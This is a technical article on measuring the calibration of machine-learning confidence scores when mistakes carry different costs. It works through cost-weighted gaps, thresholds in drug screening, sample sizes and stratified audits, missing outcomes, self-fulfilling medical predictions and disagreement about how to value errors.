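Multicalibration can't detect errors in groups that nobody included. A bank that checks age and sex but not whether customers have a second card could miss its model's overconfidence about travellers who depend on a single card. Including every possible group wouldn't work either. Hansen and colleagues point out that almost any imperfect model fails on some group, such as the cases it got wrong. An organization therefore needs to choose cost features before it looks at the mistakes.

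### When ordinary calibration is enough

Some decisions don't need these stronger checks. Gopalan and Hu show that when the outcome is yes-or-no, and a decision-maker's gains and losses depend only on the action and the outcome, the decision-maker can treat calibrated scores as if they were true probabilities. No other way of turning the scores into actions would give a better average result.

In Chow's setting, every mistake has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a fixed loss. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* proves that confidence is calibrated exactly when every decision-maker in this setting can calculate their average loss in advance and can't reduce it by using the rule meant for a different abstention loss. Decision calibration extends these guarantees beyond this special case to other sets of losses.

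Different definitions of calibration can give different results when there are more than two outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the main definitions coincide under suitable choices, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025). Even then, a system can meet one standard and fail another. The paper describes a Wisconsin system that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The high-risk pupils graduated least often, so the categories were in the right order, but the average predicted chance of graduating in each category didn't match the actual rate. The schools might still be able to estimate their losses correctly, depending on which losses they cared about.

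Calibration decision loss measures how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting miscalibrated scores. For each decision, it compares the average payoff from trusting the scores with the best average payoff anyone could get by interpreting the same scores differently. The loss is the largest difference across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model always gives a 50% chance to an event that happens 52% of the time. Someone bets on whether the event will happen, winning 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. At the predicted 50%, both bets look equally good, so they might bet against the event and win 48% of the time instead of 52%. This lowers their expected winnings by 0.04, twice the model's ECE of 0.02.

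Gopalan and Hu report that the loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.05 corresponds to a loss between 0.0025 and 0.10. A low ECE limits the damage for anyone whose payoffs are the same in every case, but it is hard to tell from a moderate ECE how serious the damage is.

These guarantees fail when the harm from a mistake depends on something the score doesn't capture. Among cases with the same score, a calibrated model can still be wrong more often on those where a mistake does more harm.

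*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* assumes that losses don't depend on the features of a case, and notes that decision rules which use those features require tools such as multicalibration. In the worked example, the 95% scores are right on average, so the calibration decision loss is 0. But someone who could identify the cases where mistakes do the most harm would avoid a net loss of 30.5 by not acting on them. The measure leaves out this loss because it covers only rules based on the score alone.

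### A cost-weighted gap

One way to include costs is to compare the harm that the confidence scores imply with the harm that actually occurs. Let Y be 1 if an action was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let c be the cost of a mistake in that case. If the scores were accurate, the average harm per action would be E[c(1 − s) | act]. The actual figure is E[c(1 − Y) | act]. Subtracting the first from the second gives the cost-weighted gap:

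E[c(s − Y) | act].

A positive gap means the system does more harm per action than its confidence implies. This calculation follows from the definitions and is not an established standard. Here is the calculation for the 200 actions with 95% confidence.

| | Ordinary cases | Costly cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Mistakes implied by the scores | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Actual mistakes | 3 | 7 | 10 |
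| Difference | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Cost of each mistake | 1 | 20 | – |
| Extra harm | −3 | +60 | +57 |

The gap is 0 without the costs and 57/200, or 0.285 per action, with them. Dividing 0.285 by the average cost of 8.6 gives 0.033, so the model is overconfident by 3.3 percentage points when each case is weighted by its cost.

The gap is useful even without exact figures for how bad each mistake is. It would be 0.06 if a serious mistake were five times as bad as an ordinary one, and 0.585 if it were 40 times as bad. The gap is positive whenever serious mistakes are worse, but its size depends heavily on how much worse they are.

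Gopalan and Hu describe a family of calibration errors that multiply the difference between outcome and score by a weight that depends only on the score. All 200 actions have the same score, so any such weight would give a gap of 0. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) defines multicalibration using weights that can also depend on the features of the case. The cost-weighted gap is one test of this kind, using cost as the weight and including only the cases acted on. The gap is always 0 if the model is calibrated given the cost feature.

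A gap of 0 doesn't prove that a model is calibrated given the cost feature, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the four-cell example with costs of 1 and 20, the gap is 0 when the system acts on every case but 0.95 when it acts only at 90% confidence. Overconfidence about rent payments could also cancel out underconfidence about hospital bills if mistakes about both cost the same. An organization should therefore calculate the gap at the threshold it uses, and separately for each important kind of case.

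The gap also doesn't reflect a rise in harm that the scores correctly predict. In the earlier variation with a 5% mistake rate in both kinds of case, harm per action rose to 0.81 but the gap was 0. The gap excludes the benefits of correct actions and what happens after an abstention, so a system could have no gap and still do little good.

Calculating the gap requires knowing c, the harm a mistake would do, for right actions as well as wrong ones. A bank may learn from a complaint how much harm a wrong block did, but when a block is correct, it can't observe the harm a mistake would have done. The bank therefore has to estimate c for every case from features such as the amount and purpose of the payment. If it underestimates the harm to travellers with only one card, the calculated gap will be too small.

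The gap is a simple average and needs no bins, but a few costly mistakes can dominate it. One more mistake in the costly cases would raise it from 0.285 to 0.385. Even if the model were right 95% of the time in costly cases, it would have about an 11% chance of making seven or more mistakes in 80 such cases. An organization would therefore need many more outcomes before drawing a firm conclusion.

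### Weighting mistakes instead of confidence

Kang and Mussmann's measure, which divides the cost of a model's mistakes by the cost of getting every case wrong, also gives costly cases more weight. In the worked example, the measure is 8.3% at the high threshold, while the confidence scores imply 5%. Multiplying the difference by the average cost of 8.6 gives the gap of 0.285. But the measure doesn't use the confidence scores, so it can't detect overconfidence. It would still be 8.3% if the model gave all 200 actions 99% confidence.

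For comments, and for photographs of turkeys that might have injuries, Kang and Mussmann defined the cost of a mistake as the absolute value of the logarithm of (yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1). A vote of 10 to 0 gives a cost of about 2.4, and a vote of 6 to 4 gives about 0.34, so misjudging the clear case counts about seven times as much. For blood pressure, they used the distance from the threshold for hypertension. In the two additional tests, the share of the possible cost was lower than the error rate, at 4.2% compared with 6.7% for turkeys and 14.8% compared with 21.7% for blood pressure.

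Error should be measured on the cases a system acts on, as the turkey photographs show. Training that emphasized photographs with high error costs reduced the model's cost-weighted error from 4.2% to 3.6% when it classified all of them. When it classified fewer than about half, it did worse than the model with standard training. An organization that used only a model's most confident predictions would have chosen the wrong model by comparing error on all the photographs. Abstaining generally reduced cost-weighted error on all five datasets, but none of the cost-based training methods helped consistently.

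A model's judgment of how clear a case is may also be a poor substitute for human votes. Kang and Mussmann used a language model's ratings to set the costs of mistakes, and these correlated only weakly with the costs set from human votes (0.09 for comments and 0.25 for turkeys, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

### Separate thresholds in drug screening

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) studied models that predict the properties of chemical compounds so that laboratories can test fewer of them. In one dataset of 2,039 compounds, 23% can't pass from the blood into the brain. The models' ECE on this dataset was between 0.04 and 0.10, so they were at worst moderately miscalibrated.

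The researchers used prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. A list with one label counts as a confident answer, and a compound whose list has both labels goes to the lab. With one threshold for all compounds, the lists included the right label 90.2% of the time, just above the 90% target. The rate was 98.1% for the common class but only 64.8% for the rare one.

A shared threshold fails in this way because the model's confidence is higher for the common class. A threshold that keeps 90% of the correct labels overall keeps nearly every common one and drops many of the rare ones. The common class is 3.26 times as large, so each percentage point it is above the 90% target puts the rare class 3.26 points below it. The common class is 8.1 points above the target, so the rare class should be at about 63.6%, which is close to the measured 64.8%.

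| Dataset | Rare class's share of compounds | Right label included, shared threshold | Right label included, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Passing into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Toxicity in a laboratory test | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

The last two columns cover only the rare class. Separate thresholds brought that class close to or above the target on every dataset. In the brain dataset, they also raised the accuracy of confident answers about rare compounds from 58.4% to 88.8%. The low accuracy on rare compounds under the shared threshold was not apparent from the accuracy of all confident answers, which was 89.7%.

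To estimate what this was worth, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov scored each right answer +1, each wrong answer −5 and each lab test −0.5. The results per 1,000 rare compounds were as follows.

| | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 840 | 870 |
| Right answers | 491 | 773 |
| Wrong answers | 349 | 97 |
| Lab tests | 160 | 130 |
| Total value | −1,337 | +220 |

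Sending all 1,000 to the lab would have scored −500, so the shared threshold did worse than using no model. The separate thresholds remained better for rare compounds when the researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 50 and the penalty for a lab test from 0.2 to 2.

However, these totals leave out the common class, where the share of lists that included the right label fell from 98.1% to 89.6%. Across all the compounds, the number of lists without the right label hardly changed, from about 98 per 1,000 to 102, because the separate thresholds cut these failures from about 83 to 23 in the rare class but raised them from about 15 to 80 in the common one. The average list also grew from 1.05 labels to 1.26, which means more lab tests. The separate thresholds therefore benefit the whole screening program only if mistakes about rare compounds are sufficiently worse than mistakes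 about common ones, but the researchers treated both as equally bad.

Calibrating by class also can't detect differences within a class. In one test, the shared threshold led to confident mistakes about 9 of 13 rare compounds built around a plain benzene ring, a structure common in both classes. If some of those mistakes were especially expensive for a laboratory, it would still need to check them separately.

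## Collecting the outcomes needed to test confident predictions

To measure calibration where mistakes cost most, an organization needs to know which of its confident predictions were right. Its existing records may contain very few costly cases, or only the cases that somebody decided to investigate. It can avoid both problems by planning a test in five steps:

1. Choose the cost features, such as payment amount or severity of illness, before anyone looks at the model's mistakes.
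2. Ask the people who would bear the cost of a mistake how bad it would be.
3. Divide the cases by confidence and cost, pick cases at random within each group, and check extra costly ones.
4. Establish the right answer for each case without using the model's prediction.
5. Report error rates and harm for each group, with intervals that show how far chance could have shifted them.

### How many cases to check

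Suppose an organization checks 300 confident actions and finds no mistakes. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would make no mistakes in 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the check puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, finding no mistakes in n cases puts the rate below about 3/n, so confirming that a model is right 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

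It also takes many cases to show that an error rate is higher than promised. In the worked example, the model's confidence of 95% promised an error rate of 5%, but it was wrong in 8.75% of the costly cases. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.0875 × 0.9125)) / (0.0875 − 0.05)]²,

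or about 250. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The example had only 80 costly cases. With that many, the test raises an alarm only if the model makes at least eight mistakes, and a model with a true error rate of 8.75% makes that many only 40% of the time. The seven mistakes in the example are consistent with any true error rate from about 4.3% to 17%, so we can't tell from them whether the model was overconfident.

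Testing many features makes false alarms likely. If a bank tests a perfectly calibrated model on 20 unrelated features, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the chance to 0.25% for each test keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each group then needs about 510 cases instead of 250. Choosing two or three features in advance reduces the number of cases needed.

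Sometimes an organization can't yet draw a conclusion from the outcomes it has collected. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a method for auditing the labels AI models give to records that reaches a conclusion only if its interval is clear enough. In one test, a pilot of 400 records found four missed cases and was inconclusive, while a pilot of 1,500 records was enough to decide which records to check next.

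The bootstrap, a common method that recalculates a figure on random resamples of the data, can give unreliable confidence intervals for calibration error. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often, especially for models with small calibration errors.

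### Checking more of the costly cases

Suppose a bank's system takes 100,000 actions a year, with the same mix of cases and error rates as at the high threshold in the worked example. If the bank checked 480 actions at random, about 192 would be costly cases, fewer than the 250 it needs. It could instead check 400 costly cases and 80 ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary cases | Costly cases |
|---|---|---|
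| Actions | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Actions checked | 80 | 400 |
| Mistakes found | 2 | 35 |
| Error rate | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| Estimated mistakes among all actions | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The error rate among all the checked cases is 37/480, or 7.7%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents high-harm cases. Reweighting corrects this by counting each group in proportion to its real size, which gives an estimate of 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 actions, or 5%. With harms of 1 and 20 per mistake, the average harm per action is 0.715, as before.

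The expected cost-weighted gap is 0.285 with either sample, but its 95% margin of error is about 0.32 with the random sample and 0.22 with the sample that includes additional costly cases. With typical results, only the second sample would show that the gap is above zero. A random sample would need about 1,000 cases to be as precise.

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of checks between groups so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Each group's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of whatever the organization is measuring. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman* that when checks are more expensive in some groups, each share should also be divided by the square root of the price of a check. In the example, the formula assigns 461 of the 480 checks to costly cases. This improves the margin only from 0.22 to 0.21, and the remaining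 19 checks would reveal little about the error rate among ordinary cases.

The formula also depends on standard deviations that the organization has to estimate from a first sample. If it checks 20 costly cases, there is a 16% chance that it finds no mistakes. A rule that used this result directly would set the standard deviation for costly cases to zero and assign the remaining checks elsewhere. In Morikawa and colleagues' test on the CivilComments data, simple rules could perform more than ten times worse after a small first sample. Their method, which allows for uncertainty in the estimates, reduced the average squared error by about 7–14% compared with checking equal numbers from each group.

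*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) likewise reports that Neyman allocation did worse than simple random sampling on some tasks. Sampling each group in proportion to its size was safer but never produced the largest gains.

### Establishing the right answer

Reviewers should judge each case before they see the prediction, because knowing that the model was 97% confident may incline them to agree with it. If they still overlook 40% of the model's errors, a true error rate of 8.75% will look like 5.25%, close to the promised 5%.

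Official records can also hide enough mistakes to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined how much undetected crime would overturn a finding that scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, were equally calibrated for Black and white defendants. Undetected reoffending by only 4% of white defendants could be enough, depending on those defendants' scores.

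Some patients' outcomes cannot be found in any record. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone learns if a patient would have recovered. The researchers asked experts to judge what would have happened. They evaluated these patients separately from those with a clear outcome, because the experts' judgments are informed guesses.

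### When outcomes are missing on one side of the threshold

A lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, so it can measure its mistakes there but can't tell how many good applicants it turns away.

Other systems receive the outcome only when they abstain. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small device that answers easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a more accurate model on a server. The device gets no feedback on its own answers. A hospital would have the same problem if doctors read only the scans on which its model had low confidence. It would have no outcomes for the confident predictions, and the model's accuracy on the low-confidence scans wouldn't show how often its confident predictions were wrong.

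Missing outcomes can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. In simulations for *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), such a model appeared to overstate risk when patients without the disease were more likely to have a recorded outcome, and to understate it when patients with the disease were. Giving more weight to the kinds of patients whose outcomes were recorded less often recovered the true calibration, but in practice this requires knowing how likely each patient was to have a recorded outcome.

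Weighting can't always correct a model that learned from the wrong cases. In the heart study described earlier, Schubert and colleagues also trained a model only on unstable angina, a condition that can occur without changing the electrocardiogram. Among untested patients, it scored 0.310, meaning it ranked them mostly in reverse order. Models trained on conditions that show up on an electrocardiogram scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the same patients.

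### Random checks

An organization that checks cases at random knows how likely each one was to have its outcome recorded. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose a system that sends every decision below a confidence threshold to an expert and also checks a small random share of those above it. If an organization checks 5% of the confident decisions, each mistake it finds in that sample represents about 20 among all the confident decisions. Ten mistakes in 500 checks would suggest about 200 among 10,000 confident decisions, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 to 365.

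The system raises the threshold when these checks find mistakes and lowers it when mistakes turn up among the less confident decisions. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, if mistakes keep occurring, the share of them that goes unreviewed settles at a chosen level even if the confidence scores are poor. Their proof assumes the expert is always right, and it counts every mistake equally. To limit harm, an organization would have to weight mistakes by the harm they cause or run the method separately for cases where mistakes are especially harmful.

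A lower rate of checking lets more mistakes through before anyone notices. If a model keeps making the same confident mistake, an organization that checks 1% of cases will catch it on the hundredth occurrence on average, and one that checks 10% will catch it on the tenth. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends similar checks for companies that release software changes based on offline tests alone. Such a company should run a full experiment on a random fraction of these releases, because it can't tell from unaudited releases whether its rule for choosing them works.

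Some random checks burden the people checked. The IRS's random audits, which supplied the data for the tax studies, can mean a great deal of time, stress and professional fees for people who reported their taxes correctly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes these people as "guinea pigs" and recommends paying them. In 1995, a congressional committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for such costs, but the proposal failed, and the IRS stopped the audits under pressure. Until it resumed them about a decade later, it had to choose its ordinary audits using outdated formulas, which probably led it to audit more people who had done nothing wrong.

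An organization can review a blocked payment afterwards with little burden on the customer, but it can observe some outcomes only by withholding an action it believes is right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hospitals collecting data by withholding a model's recommended treatment from some patients. This is easiest to justify when doctors don't know whether the treatment helps.

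### Harmful predictions that look accurate

Complete and correct outcomes can still be misleading if the prediction helped to cause them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model uses tumor growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

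Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | All | Only those with slow-growing tumors |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
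| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better after the change because its low predictions lead to earlier deaths. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working well.

The reverse can happen when a model helps. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to the people with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks and the model's AUROC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a useful model.

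At first, a calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new outcomes, it would predict 20% and look calibrated while the harm continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect.

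Their proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients who all received the same treatment before, and they used simulated rather than real patients. They argue that the best test is to give the model to a random selection of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is a weaker test, because other things may have changed at the same time.

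In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random, before anyone trains a model, to test whether predictions affect outcomes. By their formula, the test needs about 40 people per group to detect a change in an outcome's rate from 40% to 20%, but about 12,000 per group to detect a change from 20% to 19%. At those sizes, it would detect the change only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take roughly twice as many people. Giving patients random predictions would also be hard to justify if doctors acted on them.

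### When people disagree about the costs

Even with good outcome data, critics could object that nobody can quantify the harm of a missed cancer or a false accusation, and that people who try will disagree. Surveys about cancer screening support this objection. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked how many false alarms people would accept to find one more bowel cancer. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients, the highest number the experiment offered.

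Each false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told patients that one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. At that rate, the patients' median limit on false alarms works out to eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found. Thirty-eight percent of patients and 6% of professionals wouldn't name a limit.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 people in the UK for *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* and found that only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. About two-thirds mostly chose screening because it prevents deaths, and their answers implied that they would probably accept it even if it brought only harms. Estimates in *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs* of the harm from a false alarm in breast screening range from nothing to the equivalent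 of losing about three months of healthy life.

Refusing to weight mistakes doesn't avoid the choice, because an ordinary error rate weights them all equally. Some disagreements about weights also matter less than they seem, because a confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of harms to benefits. According to *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, one study found that health professionals would pay €138 to raise the detection rate by 1% and €267 to reduce the false positive rate by the same amount, while women would pay €53 and €112. Despite the large difference in amounts, both groups valued reducing false positives about twice as highly as raising detection.

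An organization can therefore agree before the test on a range of values for the harm a mistake does, and report which conclusions hold across the whole range. The table shows this for the worked example, counting a right action as a benefit of 1.5 and a mistake in an ordinary case as a harm of 1.

| Cost of a mistake in a costly case | 5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted gap | 0.06 | 0.285 | 0.585 |
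| Change in harm per action from the higher threshold | −0.09 | +0.135 | +0.435 |
| Average value of each action in costly cases | +0.93 | −0.38 | −2.13 |

The gap is positive at every harm value in the range, so everyone can agree that the model does more harm than its confidence implies. Total harm also falls at every value. But harm per action rises only if a mistake in a high-harm case has a value above 11, and acting in those cases does more harm than good only if the value is above about 15.6. People who set it at 20 or 40 would stop acting in those cases, while someone who set it at 5 would continue.

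These figures treat the 8.75% error rate as exact. With only 80 costly cases, acting could stop being worthwhile at a cost anywhere from about 7 to 33. If the bank checked 400 and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to between 11 and 22, and the people who chose 5 and 40 would know that further checking was unlikely to change their minds.
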